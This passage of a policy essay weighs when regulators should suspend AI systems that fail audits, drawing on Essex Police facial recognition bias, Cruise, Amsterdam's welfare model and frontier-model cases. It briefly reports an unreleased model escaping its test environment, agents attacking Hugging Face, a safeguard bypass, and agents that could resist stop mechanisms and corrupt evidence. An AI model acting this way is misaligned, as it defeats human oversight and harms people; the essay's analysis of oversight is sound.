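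The list also includes hiring, but in August the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). New York City has the same loophole, since an employer there can avoid an audit by giving the tool's score a little less weight.

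The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summed up the memorandum's first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged DHS more harshly, arguing in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards the administration had set.

If the threat of a stop makes agencies put safeguards in place, few systems will need stopping, so it would be unfair to judge the rule only by how many systems it stopped. The returns from Veterans Affairs and even DHS suggest that the threat had some effect. But none of the agencies named here announced that it had stopped a system for failing a test. The agencies made every visible change themselves, and these changes came from missing paperwork, new labels or unexplained decisions. An agency that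 expects nobody to check its labels can easily use them to avoid having to stop a system.

### Essex Police and the faces it recognised too well

The British case from 2026 did begin with a measurement. Essex Police, a force east of London, used live facial recognition cameras mounted on vans. The software compares each passing face with photographs of people on a watchlist, gives each pair a similarity score, and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold.

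University of Cambridge researchers tested the system by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in real use. At the force's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It rarely misidentified anyone. It was better at recognising men than women, and significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups.

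A system that works better for Black people can still be biased against them, because a correct match here means that the police stop someone. Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past the cameras, which pick out 60 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. A third more Black people than white people would then face arrest, even though equal numbers were wanted. More of the white suspects would also get away, and their victims could reasonably complain about that too.

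The wrong matches suggested the same bias. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each misidentified person had a one in four chance of being Black, four or more out of six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black about 17% of the time, so one fewer Black person among the six would have made the result unremarkable. The finding on correct matches is stronger than this one.

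Both results would follow if the software tended to give Black faces higher similarity scores, because more of their matches, both correct and incorrect, would then pass a single threshold. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause and report that experts believed a change of settings could fix the problem.

The National Physical Laboratory (2026), the UK's national measurement institute, evaluated version Apollo 4 of the Corsight software for police science bodies. Black men were again the most likely to be correctly matched and white men the least, but this time the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the Cambridge result was a fluke, especially if the software changed between the tests.

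### How Essex stopped and restarted

Essex Police paused the cameras itself, without an order from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The public learned of the pause in March 2026 from the ICO, which said that Essex had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks" and warned other forces to take precautions. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO's own audit gave Essex a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition. That audit concerned data protection, so a force could get an acceptable result even if its cameras recognised one group more readily than another.

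In a February assessment of the cameras' effect on equality, Essex Police (2026) listed the Cambridge study, accreditation to ISO 42001 (the management standard that sets no limit on bias), and a commercial audit that included tests for bias.

Essex Police described the pause and its end in the same statement to reporters. The force said it had worked with the provider to review the results and update the software, asked for further academic assessment, and revised its policies, and was now confident that it could start using the cameras again. It believed that the update had corrected the problem, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. By 20 March it was set to resume, according to *BBC* (2026), a summary of the broadcaster's coverage by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force's statement didn't say when the pause began, so it doesn't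 show how long the cameras were off.

The weak point is how the system returned to use. The force itself stopped the system, judged the repair and decided to restart, and its statement did not mention repeating the walk past the vans with the new software. Even a repeat might not settle much, because if a quarter of 188 participants are Black, all 188 are on the watchlist and each counts once, a gap of ten percentage points would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Repeated walks by the same people would help somewhat, but showing that a gap of that size has gone would take several times as many participants.

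Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology altogether, objected that Essex had scanned 2.5 million people before the problem was found, and accused the force of taking the provider's claims at face value. The criticism of the timing is fair, since the Cambridge research ran from January to June 2025, when the cameras were already in use. But Essex Police (2026) notes that the force itself commissioned independent studies.

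The pause probably did little to disrupt policing in Essex. Live facial recognition supplements ordinary policing, so officers could keep looking for wanted people by other means, and Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge finding that the cameras had no noticeable effect on crime there. However, the Home Office credits the cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025. A force that relied on them that heavily would find it harder to do as Essex did and stop using them after one adverse study.

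### One crash ends Cruise's driverless service in California

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

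The department cited danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. It said Cruise had at first shown it footage that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

Before the suspension, in August 2023, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But Cruise lost its permits because of one very serious event and doubts about whether the company was telling the truth, not because it failed a second check of the same requirement.

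Cruise could have ended its suspension by satisfying the department. It never resumed driverless service in California because its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension. San Francisco still had driverless taxis because Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits.

### Amsterdam's repaired model fails again

The closest example of repeated failure is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tried hard to make it fair. When staff tested it on past applications, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. They adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed.

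The city then tried the repaired model on real applications in 2023. This time it was biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city withdrew the model later that year without setting conditions for its return, and left the work with its caseworkers.

The model failed two checks for different faults, because the repair between them had removed the first. If the city had written its requirement as "no bias against people without Dutch nationality", the model would have failed once and then passed, but it failed twice under a requirement that no group should be wrongly flagged much more often than another. A law that counts failures would have to choose between those wordings before the first audit. Amsterdam stopped without such a law because it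 could compare the model directly with the caseworkers already doing the job, and the model had no advantage over them to offset its bias.

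## Should repeated failure lead to suspension?

Amsterdam lost little by giving up its welfare model, because its caseworkers were already doing the job just as well. The decision to suspend is harder when a failing system still makes fewer mistakes overall than whatever would replace it.

### The case for a stop

For some providers, paying fines is cheaper than repairing the system. Suppose a hiring tool earns its provider $300,000 a month, a repair would cost $1 million, and the fine for not making it is $50,000 a month. The fines would take 20 months to equal the cost of the repair. If a regulator suspended the tool instead, the lost income would exceed that cost in less than four months.

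Eight US states also sought more than money when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They asked for financial penalties and an order limiting which models the company may develop, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But the hiring tool example is an argument only against small fines. A fine of $400,000 a month would put more pressure on the provider than the suspension would.

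A larger fine still does not help the people harmed by a fault while the provider repairs it. Liberty (2026), a British human rights group, raised this problem after Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras. Its director, Akiko Hart, warned that the technology would go on misidentifying members of the public, and called on the government to stop the rollout until strong legal safeguards existed. Her proposal goes further than suspending systems that fail an audit, because it would also stop police forces from using cameras that had passed every test. But the moral point behind it is a good one, because after a failed audit the provider knows about the fault, and the people harmed by it never agreed to bear it. However, the fallback used during a suspension also makes mistakes, and if the regulator knows how often, those mistakes are just as foreseeable.

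Suspending a model also gives its provider a reason to fix the problem quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a US government order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 with filters that diverted questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department, citing a way around the safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the method and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

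The case is only weak evidence that stopping the models speeds up repairs. Nineteen days is quick for a repair, but Anthropic might have built the filter just as quickly with the models still running.

AI systems that cause harm usually keep running. Perez had two language models from different companies classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final sample. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the reason depended on the type of harm. With biased risk scores and other economic or social harms, someone could often have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to. With vehicles and robots, the means of stopping them was mostly missing.

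This is a good argument for giving some authority the power to stop biased systems. It doesn't show that stopping them would have been right in 80% of the cases, because some of those systems may have been better than the alternative. A database of harms also isn't designed to record useful systems that someone stopped by mistake.

### The case against

Suspending a system also takes away whatever good it does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they give resistance to the cars as an example of defending the status quo at the expense of progress. Suspending one company need not remove the benefit if a competitor can take over, as Waymo did in San Francisco after Cruise lost its permits, but a government benefits system usually has no competitor.

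*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses what US courts should do about unlawful government AI, warns that striking down an agency's action may be impractical or harmful when the system decides large numbers of claims. It suggests that courts could instead send the matter back to the agency without striking the action down, or order the agency to fix a specific failure. It also accepts that striking the action down may be necessary if the AI systematically denies benefits to people who are entitled to them.

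The fallback may also have got worse since the AI system was introduced. A power company that has let its experienced operators go can't quickly return to manual control. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

Another objection is that audits are too unreliable to justify a penalty as severe as suspension. A fair hiring tool can fail a small audit by chance more than one time in ten. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the lack of a standard method and standard auditor qualifications among the limits of outside audits. A larger second audit by a different auditor removes most of the risk of failing by chance, but it doesn't help where researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the safety or bias problem.

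The threat of suspension could make auditors less willing to do audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers, and that an auditor who reports a failure in good faith might be sued by a company whose share price then falls. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Suspension would add to the losses a company could sue over. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but want legislators to define it carefully, so that at least one of the developer and the auditor is liable for any harm.

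Providers can also hide a fault or relabel a system to avoid suspension, as several US agencies may have done around their April deadline. Regulators could discourage this by penalizing hidden faults much more heavily than admitted ones. Suppose admitting a fault costs a provider one month of sales, and hiding it costs twelve months if the regulator finds out. Hiding then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in twelve. Weak regulators may not catch even one hidden fault in twelve, as New York City's record of missed violations suggests.

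Finally, large companies survive a suspension more easily. A provider with one product, $700,000 in the bank and running costs of $200,000 a month would go bankrupt after three and a half months without sales, perhaps before a six-month test of its repair has finished. A company with 50 products of the same size loses only 2% of its sales if one is suspended. This is unfair to small providers, but it would also be unfair to leave applicants with a biased tool because its maker is small. A regulator can reduce the problem by giving small providers priority for re-audits and letting them keep selling the product for uses that the fault doesn't affect.

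### A rule for deciding

Most of these objections depend on how the system compares with its fallback, so a regulator should make that comparison before ordering a stop. Write *A* for the harm per month if the AI system stays in use, *F* for the harm per month from the fallback, *T* for the number of months the repair will take, and *S* for the one-off harm of switching over and back. A suspension is worthwhile if:

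*A* × *T* > *F* × *T* + *S*

Stopping the system is justified if, and only if, the fallback does less harm than the system and the repair takes longer than *S* / (*A* − *F*) months.

For example, a public agency might use AI to decide 10,000 applications for housing help a month. The AI wrongly refuses 400 of them, while manual review would wrongly refuse 600. But half of the AI's wrongful refusals fall on a group that makes up only a tenth of the applicants.

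| Option | Wrong refusals in the group of 1,000 | Wrong refusals among the other 9,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI for everyone | 200 (20%) | 200 (2.2%) | 400 |
| Manual review for everyone | 60 (6%) | 540 (6%) | 600 |
| Manual review for the group only | 60 (6%) | 200 (2.2%) | 260 |

A full stop adds 200 wrong refusals a month, while a stop for the group alone removes 140 and makes nobody else worse off. If training the reviewers delays some applications and causes 210 wrong refusals, the smaller stop is worthwhile if the repair takes longer than a month and a half (210 ÷ 140). It is also much easier to staff. At half an hour per application, reviewing 1,000 takes 500 hours a month, while reviewing all 10,000 takes 5,000.

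The rule assumes that the repair takes equally long whether the faulty AI stays in use or is fully stopped. If a full stop makes the provider work faster, it can be the better choice even though the fallback is worse. Suppose the repair takes six months with the faulty AI in use, and the agency wrongly refuses 2,400 people in that time. If a full stop gets the repair done in two months, the agency wrongly refuses 600 people a month during the repair and 220 a month afterwards, for a total of 2,080 over the same six months. Before counting the cost of switching, a full stop leads to fewer wrong refusals than leaving the faulty AI in use if the repair takes less than about 2.8 months. But manual review for the group alone leads to only 1,560, even if the repair still takes six months.

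The figures for manual review will usually be rough, since an agency that has switched to AI may have no recent ones. It could estimate them by having reviewers decide a random sample of applications and senior staff check the results carefully. With a sample of 500, a true error rate of 6% would typically produce a measured rate between 4% and 8%, so the agency couldn't be confident that the AI's 4% was better overall. With 200 applications from the group, the range would be about 3% to 9%, still far below the AI's 20%. The evidence that manual review would help the group is much stronger than the evidence that it would increase errors overall.

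The count must also include harms other than wrong refusals. If manual review takes three months longer, some applicants may lose their homes while they wait. A reviewer who approves everyone makes no wrong refusals but leaves less housing for the people who need it most.

### Different treatment for one group

Sending one group's applications to a person and everyone else's to a machine may be unlawful. US employment law is particularly strict. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores, or otherwise alter the results of employment tests, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The city would have needed strong evidence that using the results would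 have made it liable for discrimination. An audit showing that a tool misjudges one group, rather than just selecting fewer of its members, might be stronger evidence than New Haven had, but a court could still object to a separate procedure by race.

The answer also depends on the group and the country. British law, for instance, allows an organisation to treat disabled people more favourably than others, but is much stricter about race and sex. Even where separate treatment is lawful, the agency needs to know whether each applicant belongs to the group when it decides their application, and many applicants don't disclose this.

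Dividing applications by the cause of the fault is usually better than dividing them by group. Suppose the auditor finds that the AI misreads foreign documents. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,200 submit such documents, including most of the group, and the AI wrongly refuses 230 of them. Reviewers would wrongly refuse 72, so manual review of every application with foreign documents removes 158 errors. Dividing by group removes only 140, because it doesn't help people outside the group who submit the same documents. Dividing by cause also means the agency never needs to ask anyone's ethnicity. However, someone must find the cause first, and lawyers would still need to check the arrangement, since a rule about foreign documents affects some nationalities more than others.

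If the agency can't find the cause and the law rules out separate treatment, it has to choose between keeping the AI, with 400 errors concentrated on the group, and stopping it entirely, with 600 errors spread evenly. Keeping the AI means fewer errors overall, but people in the group could reasonably object that they face a one in five chance of a wrong refusal so that others can have a one in 45 chance. Stopping it would spare 140 people in the group and wrongly refuse 340 more outside it, so stopping is better only if a wrong refusal in the group counts for at least 2.4 times as much as one elsewhere (340 ÷ 140). That might be true if the group's members are poorer or have nowhere else to apply, but it would be hard to defend if a wrong refusal harms everyone about equally.

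An agency therefore shouldn't decide whether to suspend a system on totals alone, because it could then keep one that fails a small group terribly as long as it does well for everyone else. Nor should it rely on equal error rates alone, because it can achieve them by making more mistakes about the majority. It should first look for a limit on the system that helps the group without hurting others, and weigh one group against another only if there isn't one.

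### Human review, liability and insurance

The agency could also leave the AI running for everyone and have a person check each refusal. In the housing example, this is better for the group than manual review if the checkers catch more than 35% of the wrong refusals (140 of 400) without approving many people who don't qualify. The agency would need to test this, perhaps by slipping 50 refusals it knows to be wrong into the checkers' work and counting how many they overturn. If they overturn only five, the check does little to correct wrong refusals.

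People with the power to intervene don't always use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose clothing caught in the steps. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. A reviewer looking at a wrong refusal has far less obvious evidence that something is wrong, and often has a quota to meet.

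Liability leaves the system running but makes someone pay for the damage. Colorado chose to rely more on liability when it repealed its yearly assessment requirement. The new law, explained in Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), mostly takes effect in January 2027. It divides liability for discrimination between the developer and the deployer according to fault. The developer is liable if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. The deployer is responsible for its own decisions and for uses the developer never intended. Neither can use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other.

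The law firm Goodwin expects this to encourage companies to do much of the testing that the legislature has stopped requiring, because they will want to show that they took reasonable care. Under the law, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, but the attorney general can skip the notice for a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company with a second violation may therefore face penalties straight away, but suspension is not automatic.

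Liability can compensate people whom a system has already harmed, which suspension can't do. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to harm from AI, finds that only compensation directly gives those people a material remedy. Fines generally go to regulators, and a usage ban doesn't compensate the 400 people the housing system wrongly refused last month. Liability's main weakness is that claims are hard to prove, because a refused applicant can't see the wider pattern of decisions. An audit can supply the missing evidence, which is a good reason to combine audits with liability.

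Insurance could make a provider pay for its liability risk every month. An insurer might charge more after a failed audit, or refuse to renew the policy until the provider repairs the system. But premiums reflect the claims an insurer expects to pay, not the total harm. Suppose each of the 200 wrong refusals in the affected group costs the person refused $1,000, and only one person in 50 makes a claim. The harm is $200,000 a month but the insurer pays only $4,000, so the premium will give the provider little reason to repair the system.

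These measures all work best alongside a power to suspend. For an ordinary decision-making system, a second confirmed failure should normally lead to a limit on the affected use, with human review where it has been shown to work and compensation for people already harmed. Full suspension makes sense when no limit removes the problem and the fallback would do less harm than the system, or when the provider refuses to fix the problem. Automatic full suspension after two failures would be simpler to administer, but in the housing example it would lead to 200 more people being wrongly refused every month.

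### Frontier models

For the most capable general-purpose models, the rule still applies in principle, but nobody knows the numbers it requires. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its users $500 million a month, even after they switched to an older one, and that the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. Suspension would be worthwhile if the chance of that disaster were above 1 in 2,000 a month. By the statistical rule of three, ruling out a chance that high with 95% confidence from experience alone would take 6,000 months, or 500 years, without a disaster. If the disaster could kill a large part of humanity, putting a price on it makes little sense.

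In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would at least make the assumptions public, but it wouldn't make the probabilities reliable, and no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

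A regulator should be able to suspend a frontier model after one serious warning sign, such as an escape from a test environment or a general way around its safeguards, because the model's first failure may be irreversible. Repeated failure is still useful evidence about the developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes escalating penalties for failed audits of work that goes into AI systems. If a contribution fails, the developer must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal testing, until it has fixed the problem. If failures recur or affect critical systems, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the developer must roll back the affected releases. Because this penalty applies to the unit whose work keeps failing, releasing a new version doesn't reset the count of failures.

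The effect of a suspension also depends on what people can use instead. In June, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. If that was right, a determined attacker could have switched to a competitor's model. The government did not disclose a specific national security finding, so outsiders can't judge. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That standard seems a reasonable minimum, and it would also require the regulator to test whether competitors' models have the same fault.

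OpenAI has tried stopping voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from internal testing (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). A few days earlier, it had said that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

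So a leading developer can stop for weeks and recover, which weakens the claim that any pause would be ruinous. But OpenAI set its own condition for restarting and decided when it had met that condition. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that AI policies should cover the whole industry, not one company. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't justify leaving OpenAI without an outside check in the meantime.

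A power to suspend would also need to work on systems that resist it. Perez notes that a capable AI agent can act against the mechanisms meant to stop it and corrupt the evidence on which the decision depends. Perez therefore proposes that operators maintain a way to halt an agent at every point where that is possible, and that authorities have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. A cloud company could then cut off the agent's computers without the agent's cooperation.

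### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, went much further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, the non-profits object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. To show that the companies have harmed them directly, the non-profits say they have had to divert resources from other work.

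The plaintiffs rely on a series of incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and on warnings from the companies' own leaders, rather than on a failed audit. The incidents are better evidence than the warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but this is a personal estimate about the whole technology, so a court can't use it to decide which model to stop.

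Reports of the lawsuit describe no test that a company could pass to resume work, so the request is closer to an indefinite ban than to a suspension. The eight states suing OpenAI, by contrast, want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Auditors can't yet confidently rule out misalignment, so this might also be a ban in practice. A court would find it easier to enforce specific requirements, such as isolating test systems from the internet and letting independent evaluators confirm the isolation.

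### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues think that both critics who focus on slowing AI's progress and many AI executives often ignore how much institutions affect what the technology does. They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse and failure instead of relying mainly on making each model safe. They consider this preparation, which they call resilience, the most neglected defence. An earlier paper by two of the three, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), takes a related view. It compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

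The argument for relying on resilience is strong for harms that a society can survive and learn from. If hospitals have backups and companies repair their software quickly, a cyberattack does less damage whichever model the attacker used, even one that regulators cannot suspend because anyone can download it. The argument is much weaker for a harm that leaves no chance to recover. How far to rely on resilience therefore depends largely on whether AI could suddenly cause such a harm, and the two sides disagree about that more than they disagree about audits.

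Suspending an AI system does less harm when its users can work without it. For example, a hospital can switch off a faulty system more safely if its staff stay practised at reading scans themselves. If the hospital works without the software for one day every few months and records the errors, it also gives the regulator an up-to-date measure of how well staff perform without it.
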